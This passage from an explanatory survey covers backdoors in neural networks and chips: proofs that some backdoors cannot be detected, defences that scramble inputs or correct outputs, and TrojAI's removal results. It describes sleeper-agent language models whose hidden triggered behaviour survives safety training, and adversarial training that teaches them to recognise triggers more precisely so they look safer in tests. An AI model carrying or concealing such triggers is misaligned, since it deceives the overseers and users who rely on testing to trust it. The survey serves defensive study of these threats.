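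Eggen and colleagues planted backdoors in a ResNet and a vision transformer without relying on a noisy reference, but they have no proof that their backdoors are undetectable. They explain that the 2022 proofs don't carry over because those proofs assume that clean weights come from a known normal distribution and that the attacker's direction is random. Nobody can write down the distribution of a trained network's weights, and their direction separates two classes of image, so an inspector could estimate it from the model. They still conjecture that no practical test would find the backdoors, because a trained network already contains many patterns like the planted one.

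Their results also show why a backdoor should be compared with what an attacker could do without it. In a transformer that classifies blood cells, the trigger for one pair of classes never worked on the clean model but worked on 89 per cent of pictures in the backdoored one. In another experiment, a trigger meant to make the model classify cars as trucks worked on 91 per cent of pictures in the clean model and 95 per cent in the backdoored one, so the backdoor added very little to what the attacker could already do.

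### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

An operator who monitors a model in use has an advantage over an inspector, because the attacker must eventually send the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the operator's task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function f, which answers yes or no to each input, and a probability distribution over inputs.
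2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer on x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with a probability of one half, and must say which.

Both functions must belong to a class that the players agree on, such as decision trees of a certain size.

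The trigger must be random and chosen after f, or the attacker could pass off the removal of an old exception as a new backdoor. Suppose that every function in the class answers yes to exactly one input. An attacker who knew x* from the start could choose an f that answers yes to x* and an f* that answers yes to some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function with one yes somewhere and an input to which it almost certainly answers no, and could do no better than guess.

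If computing time is unlimited, the result depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The rule "approve if income is above some threshold" has a VC dimension of 1. It can approve or refuse any single applicant, but it can't approve the poorer of two applicants and refuse the richer. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is

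1 − (about VC dimension × ε), and never less than ½.

So the defender nearly always wins if the backdoor changes a much smaller share of inputs than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

The defender wins by relearning the function from its own answers. Suppose the backdoor changes the answer on one input in a million. The defender labels 200,000 random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them and evaluates it on the suspicious input. The chance that the sample contains any changed answer is about 18 per cent. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote, as Levine and Feizi did for poisoned data. If 200,000 examples are enough to learn functions of this class well, most of the learned functions will give the original answer, and a disagreement between the majority and the suspect function exposes the trigger.

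The general strategy takes exponentially long, but it becomes efficient for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn. Some classes, such as decision trees, have an even faster defence. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about single bits of the input until it reaches an endpoint. Take a tree with 1,000 endpoints and inputs whose bits are all random. About one input in a million reaches any given endpoint 20 questions deep, so fewer than 0.1 per cent of inputs get that far. Now suppose a backdoor changes the tree's output on fewer than one input in 2⁴⁰. If the trigger's endpoint is a questions deep in the original tree and b deep in the tampered one, the two trees differ on at least one input in 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ, so a + b must be more than 40. Since a is nearly always below 20, b is nearly always above 20, and the defender can detect the trigger by counting the questions the tampered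 tree asks.

This defence examines how the function reached its answer, much as UCI and FANCI search for logic that rarely affects a chip's output. Christiano and colleagues hope to find similar defences for richer classes, but they give an example that shows the difficulty. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input. Every gate in the formula receives each combination of its inputs at least one-eighth of the time, so a search for gates with unusual inputs would find nothing.

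If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, then for circuits of any reasonable size, no efficient defender given an input and the complete circuit can tell whether the input is the trigger noticeably better than by guessing. A defender who also had the secret key the attacker used to build the circuit could easily recognise the trigger. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this kind of obfuscation. They add that trained networks may still be obfuscated in a looser sense, since people find them so hard to understand, but that access to the whole training process might compensate for this.

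### What this means for ordinary training and poisoned data

| Result | Models it covers | Inspector sees | Detection fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | any classifier | answers to queries | one-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | one hidden layer with random, untrained weights | weights and training data | lattice or planted clique problems are hard |
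| Kalavasis and colleagues | networks obfuscated before release | weights | one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | random, untrained first layer and restricted later layers | weights | m is much smaller than n |
| Choudhary and colleagues | trained image classifiers, compared with noisy copies | weights | sparse PCA is hard |
| Eggen and colleagues | trained image classifiers | weights | their conjecture is true |

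Only the first theorem covers models trained in the ordinary way without further conditions, and it applies only to inspectors who rely on queries. If one-way functions exist, people who use a model through an online service cannot rule out a backdoor planted by a capable provider, whatever queries they run. For inspectors who have the weights, none of the proofs covers a language model whose developer trained all its weights in the usual way and released them unchanged.

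The theorems also assume an attacker who can do much more than poison data. In the white-box results, the attacker chooses some of the weights or the random numbers used to generate them. Someone who slips 250 documents into a training set chooses neither, and ordinary training determines how the network stores the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues think such backdoors would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because earlier research had found statistical traces of poisoned examples in networks' internal activity. Choudhary and colleagues likewise cite recent evidence that poisoning can leave such traces.

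An impossibility theorem of this type proves that at least one backdoor escapes every efficient inspector. Other backdoors may still be detectable, just as some coded messages can be read even though unbreakable ciphers exist. The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues caught most of the backdoored models in its tests, and no theorem rules out a higher detection rate on similar models. But no theorem guarantees that a scanner will find the effects of poisoned data either, and a dishonest developer can use methods other than poisoning.

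### Readable code and unreadable weights

An even stronger impossibility result applies to ordinary software. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. It follows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it is malicious. Suppose someone adds a last line to a harmless calculation that deletes the user's files. The new program deletes the files if and only if the calculation stops, so a perfect detector of malicious programs would also solve Turing's problem. This argument doesn't apply to a neural network that gives one answer to an input of limited length, because such a network always stops. With unlimited time, an inspector could try every input.

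Yet engineers review software successfully because they can refuse any code they can't follow and ask its author to rewrite it, so they don't have to judge every possible program. Kalavasis and colleagues note that a backdoor which compares the input with a stored password is easy to find by reading the code. A reviewer would also question a signature check in a readable loan program, even though they couldn't forge a signature. The Underhanded C Contest shows that readable code can still mislead, but an attacker has to get the malicious part past people who expect to understand every line.

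A buyer can't apply the same rule to trained networks, because nobody can rewrite the weights in a readable form, and refusing every unreadable model would rule out nearly all of them. The buyer can still set narrower rules, such as a ban on obfuscation, noise added after training and random numbers that the seller chose alone. These rules would exclude most of the white-box constructions that have proofs, but the buyer would need a reliable record of the training to enforce them. Goldwasser and colleagues note that checking the training works best when the customer only rents computing power and specifies everything else. A bank that hires a company for its expertise doesn't know which training procedure to require.

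## Disabling a trigger without finding it

A user who can't find a trigger, or prove there is none, may still be able to stop it from working. One way is to change the inputs before they reach a suspect chip or model, so that the trigger never arrives intact. Another is to change the model in a way that should destroy any backdoor it contains. Changing the inputs suits chips well because engineers know exactly what each part of a chip is supposed to do.

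### Scrambling what a chip receives

Waksman and Sethumadhavan's *Silencing Hardware Backdoors* (2011) starts from the fact that a chip has to pass its tests before anyone uses it. A hidden trigger therefore can't be anything that occurs in those tests. If each unit on the chip only ever receives inputs that resemble the tested ones, its trigger should never occur. They sort triggers by how they reach a unit, and give a countermeasure for each kind:

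| Trigger | Example | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | a counter that reaches 2⁴⁰ clock cycles | switch the unit off and on before it has run longer than it did in testing |
| Single value | one secret memory address | scramble values on the way in and unscramble the results |
| Sequence | fifty reads and writes in a secret order | change the order or insert dummy operations |

Of 19 digital backdoors entered in a hardware contest, three relied on elapsed time, eleven on a single value and five on a sequence.

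A hidden trigger that waits for 2⁴⁰ cycles would go off after about 18 minutes on a chip that runs a billion cycles a second, but a simulated test may cover only ten million cycles. Switching the unit off before it has run for as many cycles as the test covered wipes the trigger's counter. The processor saves its place in the program first and carries on afterwards. The attacker can't save the counter in main memory, because the unit would have to make its first improper write during the tested period, when testers would notice it. A unit with hidden memory that keeps its contents without power could still keep count, so Waksman and Sethumadhavan suggest wearing such memory out by switching the power repeatedly, or opening a few chips to look for it.

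To scramble a value, a small trusted circuit combines it with a fresh random number, flipping each bit where the random number has a 1. Doing this again with the same number restores the value:

1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101, and 1101 ⊕ 0110 = 1011.

A memory controller can store and return 1101 as easily as 1011, so a circuit can scramble the attacker's value before the controller receives it and unscramble it when the controller returns it. If a unit calculates with the value, the circuit must be able to undo the scrambling after the calculation. For a unit that squares numbers, it can multiply the input by a random number, because (xy)² / y² = x². To get the square of 7, the circuit picks 3 at random, sends 21 to the unit, receives 441 and divides by 9 to get 49. A similar method works for RSA encryption.

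An attacker could loosen the trigger so that scrambled values sometimes set it off. But a trigger that responds to 1 per cent of all values also has a 1 per cent chance of firing in each random test, so the chance that 10,000 tests all miss it is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Scrambling stops the attacker from choosing the values the unit receives, so the failure rate that testers measure also applies to the attacker's inputs.

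Together, these measures slowed seven standard benchmark programs on a simulated processor by just under 0.9 per cent on average and about 3.4 per cent at worst. Waksman and Sethumadhavan also examined the design of a real processor, the OpenSPARC T2, and found that only three of the eleven main units in its core did calculations too complicated for simple scrambling. In *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources*, Waksman (2014) later applied the methods to a small microcontroller. The methods added about 7 per cent to its area and power, and a version that could handle wider data added another 8 per cent.

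Fully homomorphic encryption allows any calculation on encrypted data, but Waksman found that it needs far too much chip area for this purpose. A single logic gate protected this way took up almost 3 square millimetres, so a large server chip would have room for about a hundred.

The scheme assumes honest, competent testers and a digital trigger that behaves the same way every time. It doesn't cover triggers that depend on temperature or circuits that go off at random. Engineers must also add the scrambling circuits after everyone else has finished the design, so that nobody can tamper with them. An attacker could get around the scrambling by predicting the random numbers, but Waksman estimated that a circuit able to predict them would be too large to hide.

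### Buying the same unit twice

When a unit is too complicated to scramble, engineers can instead get two versions of it from separate suppliers, give both the same inputs and compare the outputs at every step. As with diverse double-compiling, an attacker would have to subvert both versions in the same way. In Waksman's measurements, this redundancy took 2.1 to 2.4 times the area of a single unit. Comparing two versions can only show that something is wrong, but adding a third would allow a majority vote on the right output.

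Redundancy works for multipliers because two correct ones always give the same product, but two good models often disagree. If two image classifiers are each right 95 per cent of the time, they may give different answers on up to 10 per cent of pictures without either having a backdoor. Two language models rarely write the same sentence, so someone has to judge whether each difference matters. Two models can also share a backdoor without their suppliers conspiring, if both developers collected the same poisoned web pages.

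### Changing the input to a model

A language model on its own doesn't need the equivalent of a power reset, because its weights don't change during use and it keeps no information between conversations unless other software stores it. But the date can reach the model as text, and a statement that the year is 2024 was enough to trigger one of the backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied.

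Scrambling text is much harder. A memory controller treats all values alike, so any reversible change will do, but a language model's answer depends on what the words mean. The multiplication trick works because every correct squaring unit follows a known rule. Nobody knows a comparable rule for disguising a question so that the model's reply can be turned into the answer to the original. Homomorphic encryption wouldn't help even if it took little compute, because it would carry out the model's own calculation on the disguised text, including any backdoor in the weights.

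The remaining option is to reword the request without changing its meaning, for instance by paraphrasing it or translating it into another language and back. This might break up a fixed string such as the word DEPLOYMENT between two bars. It wouldn't remove a trigger that is part of the meaning, such as the year or a woman's name, because a faithful paraphrase has to keep it. It could also spoil program code, contracts and anything else whose exact wording matters. The paraphraser would probably be another language model, which could have its own backdoor.

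Pictures tolerate more interference. In one TrojAI round, a team from Boston University blurred them because many triggers consist of fine, sharp detail. Another method, randomized smoothing, makes many copies of an input with different random noise, runs the model on each and takes the most common answer. Researchers developed it to defend against adversarial examples, which a little noise tends to undo. To disrupt a planted trigger, the noise has to be large compared with the change the trigger makes to the input. A user who has never seen the trigger doesn't know how much noise is enough, and adding more to be safe lowers the model's accuracy.

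Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, explain why smoothing fails against a deliberate attacker even when the noise is well chosen. Suppose a tax office buys a model that flags suspicious returns, and the seller has made it approve whatever a certain person files. Smoothing works only if the model is right about most inputs close to this person's return. The seller can make the model wrong about all of them, so that every noisy copy of the return gets the same wrong answer. This hardly affects the model's overall accuracy, because the neighbourhood of one input is tiny. If a return consists of 100 numbers, a region that spans a tenth of each number's range contains only one part in 10¹⁰⁰ of all possible returns.

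### Correcting answers without looking for a backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues propose querying the model far from the suspicious input instead of close to it. The researcher Or Zamir, who worked on the undetectable backdoors of 2022, compares this way of removing a backdoor to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from research in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers but keeps only the last four digits, and a user wants 1234 + 5678. The user picks a random number, say 3000, and asks for three other results:

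1234 + 3000 = 4234

5678 − 3000 = 2678

4234 + 2678 = 6912

The last result is the right answer, although the program never received the original pair of numbers. If the program is wrong on a random 15 per cent of inputs, all three results are right 61 per cent of the time. The user can reduce the chance of error to about 1 per cent by repeating this with 101 random numbers and taking the majority answer.

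An attacker would choose which inputs fail rather than spread the errors at random. They could make the program fail whenever the first number is 1234, which affects only one input in 10,000 but ruins the first step every time. A defence therefore has to make each query, taken by itself, look like a random input, so that the queries hit the failing inputs no more often than random tests would.

Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for tasks where the correct answer is close to a linear function of n input numbers. To check the answer for an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with x*. The method chooses them so that each point by itself is equally likely to be anywhere in the permitted range. If the model answers f₁ at distance r₁ from x* and f₂ at distance r₂ in the same direction, the answer at x* should be

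(r₂f₁ − r₁f₂) / (r₂ − r₁).

For example, answers of 26 at distance 8 and 30 at distance 10 give 10 at x*. The defender repeats this and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers don't change the result. This requires only queries, not access to the weights or training data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n.

The main drawback is that small errors grow. If the model had answered 26.1 instead of 26, the result would have been 10.5, so an error of 0.1 would have become 0.5. In general, the error can grow roughly in proportion to n, and the attacker can choose where the answer falls within that margin. With some correctly labelled examples and harmless noise in the labels, a refined version removes any consistent bias and slows the growth slightly. The method also works for polynomials of degree d, but the error can then grow by a factor of around (nd²)ᵈ, which is about 700 million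 for 100 inputs and degree 3.

For some yes-or-no decisions, the defender can build an entire clean model. If 1 stands for yes and −1 for no, any rule can be written as a sum of products of the inputs. For example, the rule "yes if x₁ or x₂ is yes" becomes

f(x) = ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂.

The defender queries the suspect model to list the products with large coefficients. A backdoor that changes the answer on one input in a million can shift a coefficient by at most two millionths, so it can't alter this list. The defender then builds a new model from the listed products, estimating their coefficients from correctly labelled examples instead of taking them from the suspect model. Any sufficiently accurate model would have led to the same list, so the attacker's choices don't influence the new model.

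This works for rules without small coefficients, including short decision trees, and for inputs whose bits are all random. The suspect model also has to be very accurate. When the smallest coefficient is ½, the guarantee holds only if the model is wrong on at most about 0.17 per cent of inputs. The user can check its accuracy with ordinary tests, but has to know or assume that the correct answers follow this kind of rule.

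These methods work even on backdoors that no efficient inspector can detect, because they don't require detection. But they rely on a pattern that connects the answer for one input to the answers for others. Goldwasser and colleagues show that without such a pattern, cleaning a model by querying it is no easier than learning the task from scratch. They see their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could one day protect real models. To use such techniques on a language model, someone would first have to find a rule for working out the right answer to one question from the answers to random others.

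### Training a backdoor away

When the input can't be changed safely, the alternative is to change the model. Developers routinely train language models to behave well before release, and one might expect this to remove a backdoor as well. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in 2024, in the experiment that gave sleeper agents their name. They planted backdoors on purpose, including the ones that Bullwinkel and colleagues later adapted, and then applied standard safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* reports that the hidden behaviour could survive all three methods they tried:

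- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers
- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers of the kind people prefer
- adversarial training, which looks for inputs that make the model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them.

A sleeper agent already gives good answers to inputs without the trigger, so training on those inputs has little to correct and does not specifically target the backdoor.

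Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. This is probably because the search for adversarial inputs finds ones that resemble the trigger, and the model learns to behave well on those while still responding to the real trigger. The model then seems safer in tests than it did before the training.

Later researchers have used sleeper agents to test detectors. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), for instance, builds on an open-source version from Cadenza Labs. Backdoors don't always last, as Souly and colleagues found with their language-switching models. Clean training may also shift the weights a backdoor uses, but users can't count on this because an attacker can plant the backdoor more firmly.

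### TrojAI's attempts at removal

TrojAI began to fund work on removal in 2022. The evaluators gave each team's program a model without saying whether it had a backdoor, sometimes with a little data. The program returned an altered model, and could add a filter for incoming inputs. Reese and colleagues describe how the evaluators scored the result:

fidelity = ((A − A′) / A) × (C′ / C),

where A and A′ are the attack success rates before and after treatment, and C and C′ are the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs before and after. If treatment reduces the attack success rate from 95 to 19 per cent and accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A method that destroys the model along with the backdoor gets a low score. For clean models, the evaluators set the first factor to 1.

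The teams tried many ways of altering a model. One method, selective amnesia, first trains the model on clean data with random labels to remove both the backdoor and the model's ability to do its proper task. Retraining on a small set of correctly labelled examples then restores that ability but, the method's developers hope, not the backdoor. Another method replaces the final layer with a fixed, symmetrical one and retrains the rest, because backdoors tend to disturb the symmetry that long training produces.

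SRI International got the best results that Reese and colleagues describe for image classifiers. Its team trained a small network on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors. The network compares a classifier's internal activity on a new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures. It then either rejects the picture or corrects the activity so that the classifier gives the right answer. The table compares both versions with a simple form of pruning:

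| Method | Trigger still works | Accuracy, models with backdoors | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Reese and colleagues also report the last score as 0.94. Either figure is impressive, but the network was trained on classifiers with known backdoors, all triggered by patches. Someone facing an unfamiliar kind of trigger would have no such training set.

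Removal worked much less well on language models. Here the evaluators measured ordinary ability with MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four choices per question. The best of the seven entries on the leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52, which overstates its success because a program that did nothing would score 1 on every clean model. After that entry's treatment, the triggers still worked 66 per cent of the time on average. In the five entries whose models still scored above 50 per cent on MMLU, the triggers worked between 59 and 77 per cent of the time. Another entry reduced this to 41 per cent, but its models scored 25 per cent on MMLU, the score expected from guessing.

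Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a trigger without harming the model's normal performance is still unsolved, and that defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean. They suggest combining methods, such as a lightweight filter that rejects suspicious inputs and a slower process that corrects the model.

The evaluators could calculate fidelity because they had planted the backdoors and kept inputs with the triggers for testing. A user who treats a downloaded model can measure how much ordinary accuracy it has lost, but can't measure the attack success rate without knowing the trigger. If the treatment fails, the model will still pass every ordinary test, as it did before.
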